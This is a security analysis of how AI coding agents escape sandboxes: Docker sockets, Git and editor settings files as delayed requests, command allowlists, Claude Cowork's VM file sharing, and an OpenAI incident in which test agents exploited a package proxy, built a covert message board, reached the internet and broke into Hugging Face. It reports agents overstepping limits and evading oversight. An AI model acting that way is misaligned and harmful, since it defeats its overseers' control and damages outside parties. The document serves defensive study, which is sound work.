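### The Docker daemon

Antigravity, Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI all confine the agent on macOS with Seatbelt, Apple's sandboxing system, which filters a process's requests to the kernel according to a profile of rules. Antigravity's profile permitted everything its rules did not forbid. The other three products had stricter profiles, which permitted only what their rules listed. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, found that the same method bypassed all three of the stricter profiles.

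With network access on, each product let the agent read files and run programs but limited its writing to the project and temporary directories. These rules applied to the agent's own processes but not to Docker's daemon, which gave the confined agent the same access as the developer. The agent could ask the daemon for a container with full privileges and, from inside it, reach the user's home directory through Docker's file-sharing system. According to NVD's record for Cursor, the agent could then, without another permission prompt, read and change the user's files and run commands on the host with the user's privileges.

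The agent itself never wrote outside its permitted directories, because Docker's virtual machine made the changes. The daemon acted as a confused deputy. The danger also exists outside AI products and macOS. GCVE's *GHSA-4xcq-3fjf-xfqw* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an earlier flaw in which an attacker with access to Docker's engine could create containers, control existing ones and, on some Windows setups, reach the host's drive with the user's privileges.

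A developer who turned on the network setting so the agent could download packages might also have given it access to Docker, because macOS treats a connection to a local socket, such as Docker's, as a network operation.

The three vendors gave Lisichkin different answers. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behavior was unintended, but declined to assign a CVE number because the escape depended on the user's configuration. OpenAI added that its current permission system blocks local sockets unless the user's profile explicitly allows them. That rule is stricter than the one Lisichkin describes testing, under which the general network setting alone was enough to allow access. The Gemini CLI team did not consider the behavior a bug, because its documentation describes the risks.

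*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 AI agents for penetration testing, or authorized attacks on a system. Eight of them gave their containers privileges beyond Docker's defaults, and three of those eight gave a container Docker's socket. The researchers gained some form of access to the host for 10 of the 12 agents, though three of those 10 had no sandbox to escape.

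### Files as delayed requests

An agent can send a request without a socket by writing instructions into the project directory, where a program outside the sandbox later reads and acts on them. This makes file access a delayed form of IPC.

This channel lacks most of the checks that a purpose-built broker can make. Chromium's browser process can identify which renderer sent each message and kill a renderer that sends a bad one, whereas a program that reads a project file usually has no record of whether the developer, an outside contributor or the agent wrote it. The agent may also have finished by the time the program acts, so a user who watches only the agent's commands will not see the effect.

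Anyone who can write to a project's Git settings can choose a program for Git to run. Git normally keeps these settings in a directory called .git inside the project. One setting names a helper program that reports which files have changed, and Git runs this helper during routine checks.

Cursor's developers had anticipated this and blocked the agent from writing to the settings file at its usual path. But Git can also keep a project's settings in a directory with a different name. Cohen explains in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (2026) that the agent could create such a repository, whose settings Cursor's rule did not cover. Cursor's Git integration detected the new repository and checked it automatically, and Git then ran the agent's chosen program outside the sandbox. Cohen used the flaw to open the Calculator app. The same command had failed inside the sandbox, so a process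 outside must have run it.

Cursor's rule checked paths for particular text, but Git located the settings in its own way. The hostname flaw in Claude Code's proxy had a similar cause.

Blocking directories by name would not have fixed the flaw in Cursor's Python extension. Python developers often give a project its own environment, a directory with a copy of Python and the packages the project needs. Microsoft's extension, which comes with Cursor, finds these environments and runs the Python program in each to learn its version. The agent could replace that program. The extension recognizes an environment by its contents, so the directory can have any name. Lisichkin (2026) confirmed this in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, using two directories whose names had nothing to do with Python environments.

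Another route came from Cursor's support for hooks in Claude Code's format. A hook can run a command when the agent finishes its turn. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* states that Cursor could run such commands from a project file without dedicated approval from the user. The advisory rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, argues that developers easily overlook borrowed formats when they protect their own product's settings.

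The longest delay was in Antigravity. Google built it on the editor VS Code, which can run a task automatically when a user opens a project. Antigravity stopped the agent from writing to several sensitive files in the project's settings directory, but it left the file that defines tasks writable. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent write a task and then ask the user to restart the editor. When the user reopened the project, the task ran on the host with the user's privileges.

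This is a sandbox escape, because code chosen inside the sandbox runs outside it. Pillar's researchers regard it as a trust problem rather than a classic sandbox escape, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*.

Other companies have found related flaws. In some of them, the malicious file comes with the project, so the agent does not have to write it. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), Check Point's research on hooks and other project settings, reports that Claude Code could run commands and leak the user's Anthropic API key when someone opened an untrusted repository. In September 2026 Manifold Security published eight findings in seven coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Grith, a security vendor, reports that all eight used the Git setting that names a helper program, and that four were still unpatched when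 Manifold published.

### Why approving commands by name fails

Some agents keep a list of safe commands that they run without asking the user. In Codex CLI, commands on this list also ran outside the sandbox. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) examined one of them, a Git command that normally displays a past change but has an option to write its output to a file. A hidden instruction could get the agent to use this option to overwrite the project's Git settings, and Git would then run the attacker's program the next time the user reviewed code changes.

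Codex had checked the command's name but not its arguments (the options and values that follow the name). The sandbox and the approval prompt both relied on the list, so one mistake in it disabled both protections. In Fogel's demonstration, Codex asked for permission to use a common download tool but ran the Git command without asking.

Fogel reported the flaw on January 7, 2026, and OpenAI released a fix on February 4. OpenAI confirmed a severity of 8.6. According to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now inspects a Git command's arguments and any settings it overrides, and asks for approval unless the command only reads data. This policy is better, but it requires OpenAI to know every Git option that can write a file or start another program.

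Even the full text of a command does not always determine its effect. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, January 2026) describes a flaw in how Cursor handled commands built into the shell. Cursor implicitly trusted these commands, even when the user's list of permitted commands was empty. They could change environment variables that other tools read, so a normally harmless command that the user later approved could run an attacker's code. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, points out that teams expect anything dangerous to appear as a prompt they can refuse, but in this case the prompt accurately showed a command that was normally harmless.

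The Codex and Launch Services findings count against the claim that escapes concentrate at brokers. In the Codex case, a setting allowed the command to run without a sandbox. Launch Services starts programs on request, but it is part of macOS and serves every application, and the main fault was Antigravity's permissive profile. The Docker finding clearly supports the claim, and the other four support it only if a file counts as a request.

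It should count as a broker failure when the agent writes a file to make a more privileged program do something and the program does it. Five of Pillar's seven findings were broker failures if such cases count, and only one was if they don't. We can't infer much about escapes in general from this proportion, because Pillar's researchers were looking for this kind of weakness.

### The dispute over severity

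Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but downgraded them as hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user, or rely on the user to trust a repository with hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google did not patch either one. According to The Next Web, Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk that coding agents introduce.

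Google's rating is easier to defend for the Launch Services finding. According to *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026), the attack worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and had set commands to run without approval. The terminal sandbox also had to be on. Lisichkin counters that people choose automatic approval when they tire of clicking, and that they turn on a sandbox because they expect it to protect them.

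The task finding is harder to dismiss because the attack bypassed Secure Mode. It required a restart, but developers restart their editors and reopen projects anyway. Google had also patched a similar flaw in Antigravity earlier. CyberScoop reports that the earlier attack combined prompt injection with the agent's permission to create files, and that it also bypassed Secure Mode.

Pillar has a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells a product that records which files an agent wrote and which programs outside the sandbox later read them, and its summary of the findings promotes that product. However, the fixes from Cursor and OpenAI show that the flaws were real.

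The published work does not establish how often such an attack would succeed. Most of Pillar's demonstrations gave the agent the malicious instructions directly, and the researchers argue that the same instructions would work from inside a document. Fogel did hide instructions in outside documentation, but the first reviewers at Bugcrowd, which received the report for OpenAI, could not reproduce the attack because the model refused to follow them. Fogel responds that a model may refuse nine times and comply the tenth, so the system around it has to be safe when it complies. This is a strong reason to fix the flaws, but it does not show how likely an attack is, and Google based its rating on how difficult the attack would be.

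A vendor that gives a flaw a low rating may also not tell users about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a flaw that Manifold Security reported to Cursor on July 20, 2026. A repository could run commands outside the sandbox before Cursor asked the developer whether to trust it. Cursor shipped a fix three days later, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

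### Published defences

Cohen and colleagues recommend that sandboxes deny everything by default. A profile like Antigravity's, which blocks only the operations it lists, can be safe only if its developers have thought of every dangerous operation that macOS offers. An allowlist is harder to write, and programs may hang until the developers discover which permission is missing. Allowlists closed the route through Launch Services in the other three products, but their developers still had to deal with Docker.

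A sandbox should therefore also block the sockets of privileged daemons unless the task needs them. Blocking them would prevent some useful work, such as tests that start a database in a container. A developer who grants full access to Docker for such tests brings the original problem back. A narrower interface that limits the agent to its own containers would avoid this.

A helper that has to act on project files can run under the same policy as the agent. Cohen proposes this for hooks, so that a command in a settings file gets no more access than it would if the agent ran it. For Git, Cohen suggests turning off the helper-program setting during automatic checks and asking the user before the editor trusts a new repository. In a test by Grith, clearing the helper-program setting each time Git runs, as Claude Code does, blocked the attack, but a protection that Git introduced in 2022 did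 not. Clearing it does not block Git's other ways of running programs, so a sandbox around the helper is the more general remedy.

Pillar also recommends tracking which files came from the user, the repository or the agent. An editor could then refuse to run settings that the agent wrote until the user approves them. macOS already does something similar. It marks files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services refuses to run marked programs. But some file systems cannot store the mark, and Antigravity's profile let the agent use one of them. Tracking works only if the record survives when files move and every program that might run them checks it.

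Moving the agent into a container or a virtual machine gives it less access to the host's programs, but some helper still has to bring its work out. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a 2026 flaw in Docker's command for copying files out of a container. The flaw also affected Docker Sandboxes. A malicious container could make the command overwrite any file that the user had permission to change, even outside the folder the user had chosen.

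The defences are most useful against programs that run automatically. They offer less protection when a developer deliberately runs the agent's code on the host, for example to try out a finished feature. The developer then has to review the code or run it in a separate sandbox.

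## File sharing and the virtual machine service in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs the code it writes in a virtual machine. That should keep the code away from Docker's daemon, Git and the other programs on the user's computer that can become unintended brokers. But Cowork still needs the user's files, and in 2026 researchers found flaws in how the virtual machine starts and how it gets those files.

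Anthropic's engineers chose a virtual machine for Cowork because office workers usually can't judge a shell command before they approve it, whereas Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can. The engineers therefore wanted a boundary that is "absolute and always-on". In a Hacker News comment, Felix, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, gave two more reasons. Claude solves many tasks by writing its own scripts, and it can configure a separate computer freely without disturbing the user's. A virtual machine also gives hard guarantees at its boundary that other kinds of sandbox did not match.

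The engineers had reason not to rely on Claude's judgement. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, Claude's other safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. The engineers concluded that only limits on the network and on access to files could have stopped the credentials from being sent.

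### How files reach the virtual machine

The virtual machine, or guest, runs Ubuntu Linux with its own kernel and file system. Cowork runs it using the hypervisor that comes with the user's operating system: Apple's on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them separate from the host.

At first, the whole agent ran in the guest. Unlike Claude Code, this version of Cowork had no outside process that could exempt a command from confinement. But Cowork was unusable whenever the guest failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop to the host and left only code execution in the guest. Its engineers thought this weakened security only minimally, because the virtual machine still restricted the code that Claude ran.

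Cowork has two routes to the user's files. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Claude's file tools run on the host, where the desktop app's permission system limits them to the folders the user has connected. Shell commands and scripts run in the guest and access the files through a file share. A component on the host serves the files, and the guest mounts them as directories in its file system. Both the desktop app and the host's file server act as brokers.

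The security company Pluto Security examined the guest on a Mac and found that when Claude requests a new folder, the desktop app shows the user a permission dialog. If the user approves, the folder appears in a directory that belongs to that session. Each session's commands run under a separate user account. A daemon called coworkd manages the guest as root, Linux's superuser account, and its configuration turns off several standard restrictions on such daemons. Pluto Security concluded that the security boundary is the virtual machine, not anything inside it. Some of what Cowork does happens outside that boundary. For example, when Claude controls a browser, it uses the user's real Chrome on the host, with the user's logins.

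A powerful daemon in the guest is acceptable if the host strictly limits what the guest can reach. Anthropic's May 2026 account said that the guest could see the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". It listed six isolation mechanisms, two of which operated outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an attacker became root in the guest.

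### Files that left through an approved address

Limiting the guest to one folder does not protect the files in that folder. Anthropic's engineers describe a case, reported by an outside researcher, in which a malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work.

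Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, which accepts a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries a token issued to that virtual machine. The engineers put this proxy inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers. The engineers' warning about home-built layers is based mainly on the original proxy's failure.

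### SharedRoot

On July 23, 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed an escape they called SharedRoot. They connected one folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent Claude a short message. Claude then read and changed files far outside that folder, "with no permission prompt anywhere", as Oren Yomtov of Accomplish told The Hacker News. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the exposed files included cloud credentials and keys for logging in to other machines. Accomplish estimated that about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on Macs had been exposed.

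The attack began with a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331. The kernel should make a private copy of certain data before changing it, but its code for managing network traffic could change the shared original instead. The researchers used this memory error to become root in the guest. According to SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), coworkd contributed because this privileged daemon shared files with the session the attacker controlled.

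The kernel flaw was already public. According to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, a patch had been available since mid-June. But the patch did not immediately protect every Linux system. On July 21, Ubuntu still listed several of its kernel versions as vulnerable or awaiting a fix.

Accomplish found that Cowork shared the Mac's whole file system with the guest, but only the guest's root user could reach all of it. An ordinary session saw just the folders the user had connected, and root access should have added little beyond control of the guest. Instead, once the researchers became root, they could read and write anything the Mac user's own account could. They did not gain administrator rights on the Mac, but a user's account typically holds the most valuable files.

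The fault in Cowork was excess authority, as it was with Tymshare's compiler. The host's file server worked as configured and returned files that Cowork had told it to share. The CyberSec Guru's *Claude Cowork Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agent Break Out of Linux VM* points out that the attack did not target Apple's virtualization software or macOS. Convenience may explain the broad share, since users can connect a folder in the middle of a session, and a daemon that already has the whole file system can mount the new folder at once.

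Anthropic's statement that nothing else on the host was visible was therefore true for an ordinary session but not for root. Restricting access to the connected folder depended on the guest's kernel, which became part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the sandbox to be secure. The Linux kernel is very large, and the untrusted code in the guest calls it constantly. Chromium's broker, by contrast, checks every request outside the confined process.

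SharedRoot counts as a broker failure, because a process outside the sandbox used the Mac user's privileges to serve files that the agent should not have had. But this failure could do no harm until the guest's Linux kernel had also failed. That the kernel failed first complicates the engineers' warning about home-built layers, since Linux is as standard as any component they use. Still, it was the company's own file-sharing arrangement that let the problem spread from the guest to the Mac.

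The risk to ordinary users is harder to judge. Accomplish's researchers wrote the message to Claude themselves, but an outside attacker would need another way to run code in the guest, such as prompt injection. Anthropic reported in May that, on one benchmark, such injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5% to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks using SharedRoot. Accomplish's researchers did not establish whether the same method works on Windows.

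### The Windows service

On Windows, a background service called CoworkVMService handles requests to the virtual machine. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Armadin got the service to remove most of the restrictions inside the virtual machine.

The service accepts commands only from programs that carry Anthropic's digital signature. Armadin's researchers could not forge the signature, but they got their own code to run inside Anthropic's signed app, and the service accepted its commands. The signature identifies the connecting program, but that program may also run code from other sources.

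The service then passed two settings to the guest without checking them. One let the caller run a command as any existing user of the guest, including root, instead of the new unprivileged user that Cowork normally creates. The other replaced the list of permitted domains for that command. The researchers used both to get root access in the guest and an unrestricted network connection, and sent the guest's password file to an outside server. The service also relied on each program to use only its own session.

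These were wrong policy decisions. CoworkVMService let the caller specify its own privileges, which is the same mistake as letting a Chromium renderer specify its own site.

This attack started on the Windows host, entered the guest, and escaped only a further layer of confinement inside the guest. It did not lead out of the virtual machine, despite SiliconANGLE's headline. The service was carrying out requests from the host, not the sandbox, so in this case it was not a broker in the narrow sense, and the finding provides little evidence about whether escapes concentrate at brokers.

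An attacker who is already on the host can still use the guest to hide. Many companies monitor their computers with endpoint detection software, which looks for signs of an attack. Anthropic confirms that this software cannot inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs, but the engineers concede that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. Armadin argues that the problem is worse now that ordinary office computers run virtual machines, which used to be mainly a tool for developers.

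### The unchecked disk image

A third finding concerns the file the guest starts from. *CVE-2026-7574* (2026), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), describes the flaw in Cowork on macOS and credits Todd Manning with finding it.

The guest's operating system is in a disk image, a single large file that acts as a hard drive. Claude Desktop, the app that includes Cowork, downloads the image in compressed form and compares its digest, a short value that changes if the data changes, with the expected one. Before later starts, it checks only that the image is present and that a separate small file names the right version, and it never rechecks the image's contents. The image is stored where the Mac user can write, so any program running as that user can alter it.

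In a test on April 13, 2026, an altered image started with no error and no new download. An attacker's code in the image would run every time the guest started, until an update replaced the file. The code could read the folders the user connected and any secrets used in the session. AHA! estimated the severity at 8.7 out of 10.

NIST's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* (2026) classifies the weakness as a missing integrity check. AHA! recommends that the app verify the whole image before each start, or that Anthropic sign the image and keep it where ordinary programs cannot change it. As in Armadin's finding, the attacker starts on the host and moves into the guest.

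### Whether these are vulnerabilities

Anthropic accepted neither Armadin's finding nor Accomplish's as a vulnerability to be fixed. Armadin reported the Windows chain on March 20, 2026, and four days later Anthropic replied that the chain did not qualify, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. Anthropic closed Accomplish's SharedRoot report as "informative" and, according to SOCRadar, treated the researchers' proposed changes as additional layers of defence. AHA! told Anthropic about the disk image on May 3 and had received no response when it published its advisory on June 23.

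Anthropic's reason is fairly persuasive for the Windows chain. A program running as the user can usually already read the user's files and connect to the internet, so it does not need Cowork to do either.

Another flaw in the same service suggests which attacks Anthropic treats as vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2026-44470 Detail* explains that CoworkVMService ran as SYSTEM, one of the most powerful Windows accounts, and did not check whether a directory it wrote to was real or a link to another one. An ordinary user could therefore make the service create a file in a protected location, and might gain higher privileges that way. Like Armadin's chain, this attack required code on the host, but in this case Anthropic published an advisory and fixed the flaw in version 1.3834.0. The service had acted as a confused deputy and given the attacker new authority over the computer, whereas Armadin's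 chain gave new authority only inside the guest.

AHA! argues that a flaw of the second kind still matters because it turns brief access to a computer into a hidden, lasting presence. This is a real harm, particularly for a company that relies on monitoring software, but a smaller one than an escape. Most desktop programs would also struggle to protect themselves from other software running under the same user account.

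The same reasoning does not apply to SharedRoot, where the attacker's code starts in the guest. The guest exists to run unvetted code, so an escape from it cannot be dismissed on the grounds that the attacker must already be able to run code there.

A better defence of Anthropic's rating is that the memory error was in Linux, that a patch existed, and that the attack depended on several conditions at once. Accomplish's answer, as reported by The CyberSec Guru, is that flaws of this type appear in Linux regularly, and under Cowork's design each new one might expose the host. Accomplish has the stronger case, because Anthropic's engineers wrote that they designed Cowork so that a compromised Claude could reach only the workspace folder until the user connected other services. By that standard, SharedRoot was a vulnerability in Cowork even though the memory error was in Linux.

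### Later fixes and the move to the cloud

Techzine reports that Anthropic released no specific patch for SharedRoot. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which closes this route because the guest no longer runs on the user's computer or shares its disk. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic wrote, in a post that Willison reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026), that users disliked how the local virtual machine affected disk space, battery life and speed, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops. These reasons, which Anthropic gave in October, had little to do with security.

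People who still run Cowork locally may remain exposed. The Next Web advises them to restrict the file share and tighten the guest's settings, but that is a lot to expect of office workers, since Anthropic supplies the guest ready-made. SOCRadar recommends checking which kernel the guest runs, because the app's version number doesn't show whether the kernel is patched. Some organizations also still use the local design. In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation for third-party deployments of Claude Desktop still described connected folders and a sandbox virtual machine on the user's computer.

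It is unclear whether the disk image flaw has been fixed. In July, Rapid7 (2026) advised users to upgrade beyond version 1.2278.0, but that is only the latest version in which AHA! had confirmed the flaw. OffSeq, which tracks vulnerabilities, listed no fixed version as of November 5. Armadin confirmed the Windows chain on version 1.9255.2.0. AHA! was testing version 1.1617.0 of the Mac app in mid-April, so if the two apps share a numbering scheme, the Windows behaviour persisted well after Anthropic rejected the report in March.

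In the cloud version, the desktop app fetches files from the user's device when the remote virtual machine requests them. The app can refuse anything outside the connected folders even if an attacker controls the whole virtual machine, which the broad file share could not do. But it has to decide on each request correctly. Anthropic's engineers note from their work on the local version that a link inside an authorized folder can point to a file outside it. The app must therefore work out where a link leads before it checks the path.

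### Sharing only the connected folder

SOCRadar calls the whole-disk share the most consequential part of SharedRoot's design and recommends sharing only the folders that the user has connected. The host has to enforce this limit. If the whole disk is shared with the guest and a daemon inside the guest limits what each session can access, an attacker who gains root there can bypass the daemon's limits.

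With the open-source virtual machine program crosvm, the host can set the limit by having whoever starts the machine specify one directory to share and give it a label. The guest mounts the share by its label and does not choose the directory, so the share works much like one of Hardy's capabilities. A root user in the guest can do what they like with the shared files but cannot reach the rest of the disk just by mounting something else. Restrictions such as read-only access belong on the host for the same reason.

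Connecting another folder during a session takes more work under this design, because the host has to add a new share or restart the machine. The extra work is modest and affects only users who add folders partway through.

Sharing only the folders a user connects protects little if those folders contain too much. Administrators can list the folders that users may connect, and Anthropic's documentation advises them to leave out the home folder, which holds login keys and files that run when a shell starts. Cowork checks a folder's real location against the list, so a link cannot get around it. However, the list would contain an attacker with root access in the guest only if the host's file server also refused to serve anything outside the listed folders.

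Even a file server correctly limited to the shared folder has to process requests from a guest that may be hostile, and a bug in the code that handles them could expose more than the folder. The guest can also write to the folder, so an editor or Git on the host may later run something the agent left there.

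## The package proxy in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Researchers looking for flaws found the ones in Claude Code's proxy, Vercel's firewall and Cowork. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found flaws on their own in a broker, the internal package server Artifactory. They used the flaws to get out of their test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

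OpenAI published the fullest account, a technical report, on August 26. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To pass a task, an agent attacks a target program and retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous security work in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

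### Why isolated containers had a package server

OpenAI ran each agent in a container with tools such as a shell and Python, and controlled the container's network access separately, with settings that varied by task. Some agents could use the web through a service called WebCache, which fetched content under central controls, while others were not supposed to reach the internet at all. But even an agent without internet access may need to install a package to do its task.

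OpenAI ran Artifactory, a commercial package proxy from JFrog, on its own research infrastructure so that the containers would not contact public package registries directly. Artifactory fetches packages from those registries and keeps copies for later requests. This reduced the containers' contact with the outside world and made installs more reliable.

Artifactory was therefore a broker in the narrow sense. It could connect to the internet, which the containers could not, and its storage outlasted any single run. It also held the key it used to sign credentials, including those of its administrators.

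### From a failed request to administrator access

Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. On May 8, a training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying and turned to Artifactory, one of the few tools it had. It attempted server-side request forgery but failed. In this attack, the attacker turns a server into a confused deputy by getting it to make a network request that the attacker cannot make directly.

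Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent with the file to upload it. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory had become an improvised message board. The agents could do this without exploiting a vulnerability because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credentials, which let them write files as well as read them.

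On May 26, agents succeeded at request forgery, partly because of what they had learned from the board, and Artifactory began relaying their requests to the internet. The same day, other agents misused WebCache. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly and used them to set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. But WebCache was a second broker with too much authority, because it was a service for fetching web content that also passed on requests that created things on an outside site.

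OpenAI started training the persistent research model on June 11, according to Willison's timeline of a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The model could use Artifactory during training and read the messages that earlier models had left there.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym became administrators of Artifactory. A flaw in how the server renewed credentials led it to make a wrong policy decision, accepting a forged credential and returning a valid one with administrator rights. The agents then installed plugins that let them run commands on the server, and they shared commands, results and credentials on the board. Late on July 4, they generated so much activity that Artifactory went down.

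### Why the first fix failed

On July 5, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorized user, unauthorized repositories and the agents' plugins. They took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running early the next day. The rebuild erased the message board. They removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the part of the server with the renewal flaw, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

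Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on July 6. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, when the server had been online for about 47 hours, an agent loaded a public bug-tracking page through it.

OpenAI had mainly closed the route by which agents became administrators. But agents did not need administrator rights to reach the internet, since they had reached it on May 26, a month before they had those rights. The rebuilt server still fetched things from outside for its callers, as a package cache has to. The agents found another way to make it fetch what they chose.

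The message board came back the same day. The new server let callers create directories without a credential, and agents wrote their messages in the directory names. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) attributes the agents' shared memory to a leftover upload credential. That may explain the board in May, but the July board appeared after OpenAI had removed the shared credential.

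A rebuild also could not undo the model's training. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents had both a message board and internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as the run went on. Serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also become more frequent. Some of this behavior had earned rewards, which made the model more likely to repeat it.

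JFrog concludes that the speed of remediation is now the leading factor in security, and points out that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. The incident's dates don't support this conclusion well. OpenAI blocked the known flaw within hours of opening its investigation, but two days later the agents were on the internet again by another route. Fast patching helps against reported flaws, but the attackers here were discovering new ones.

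The number of other vulnerabilities the agents exploited is uncertain. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for the patched version of Artifactory list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. The agents may not have exploited all eight, because OpenAI also used its own models to search critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities after the incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 9 two agents separately gained root access in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. The second then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got around them by going through Artifactory.

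The incident is some of the clearest evidence that the broker is the weak point. The agent had broken through one layer of confinement but still could not reach the internet until it used the broker. Other agents had reached the internet through the broker the day before.

The agents next collected resources outside OpenAI. They took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to relay requests and run code. They also used a previously leaked password to store files in an account at a company that OpenAI does not name. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

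Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of them return its own files, including production credentials. That afternoon, another malicious dataset made a server run an agent's commands. The weakness resembled Artifactory's because these servers handled files from strangers while holding valuable credentials.

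The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers. They gained root access on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator or host-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They kept using new credentials until July 13, when Hugging Face locked them out.

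Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports much of this account, including the entry through dataset processing and the spread over a weekend. Hugging Face published it on July 16, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. It wrote that the attacker had used two ways of running code, whereas OpenAI reports that the first malicious dataset only exposed files. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

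### The missed alerts

Several people at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. The responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

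On July 5, the responders discovered that agents had administrator access. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, which had first been observed almost six weeks earlier, or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI therefore handled the compromise mainly as a flaw to fix in Artifactory. Knowing that agents in separate runs were sharing what they found would have given the leaders a strong reason to ask what else the server allowed before restarting the tests.

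OpenAI has given two slightly different judgments of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, uses "should have" instead.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

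The alert that finally led to the agents' discovery came on July 19, eleven and a half days after they regained internet access. By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, and agents were attacking OpenAI itself. On July 13 they had exploited a flaw in how Artifactory unpacked package data, which let them run code on the server and steal its signing key. On July 19 agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from Artifactory's container to the machine it ran on. In a separate run, agents using a different research model found the stolen key and other material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and made themselves administrators again. Agents then took control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

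OpenAI began to stop the tests that day. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and the companies realized they were probably looking at the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

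### What made Artifactory a weak broker

Unlike Chromium's browser process, Artifactory could not easily tell its callers apart, because the shared credential gave many agents the same identity. Every agent could also use that credential as a starting point for exploiting the renewal flaw. Removing the credential closed that route, but the server still accepted some anonymous requests.

The agents did not need write access, since installing packages does not require uploading files or creating directories. Without write access, they could not have built either of the main message boards the way they did.

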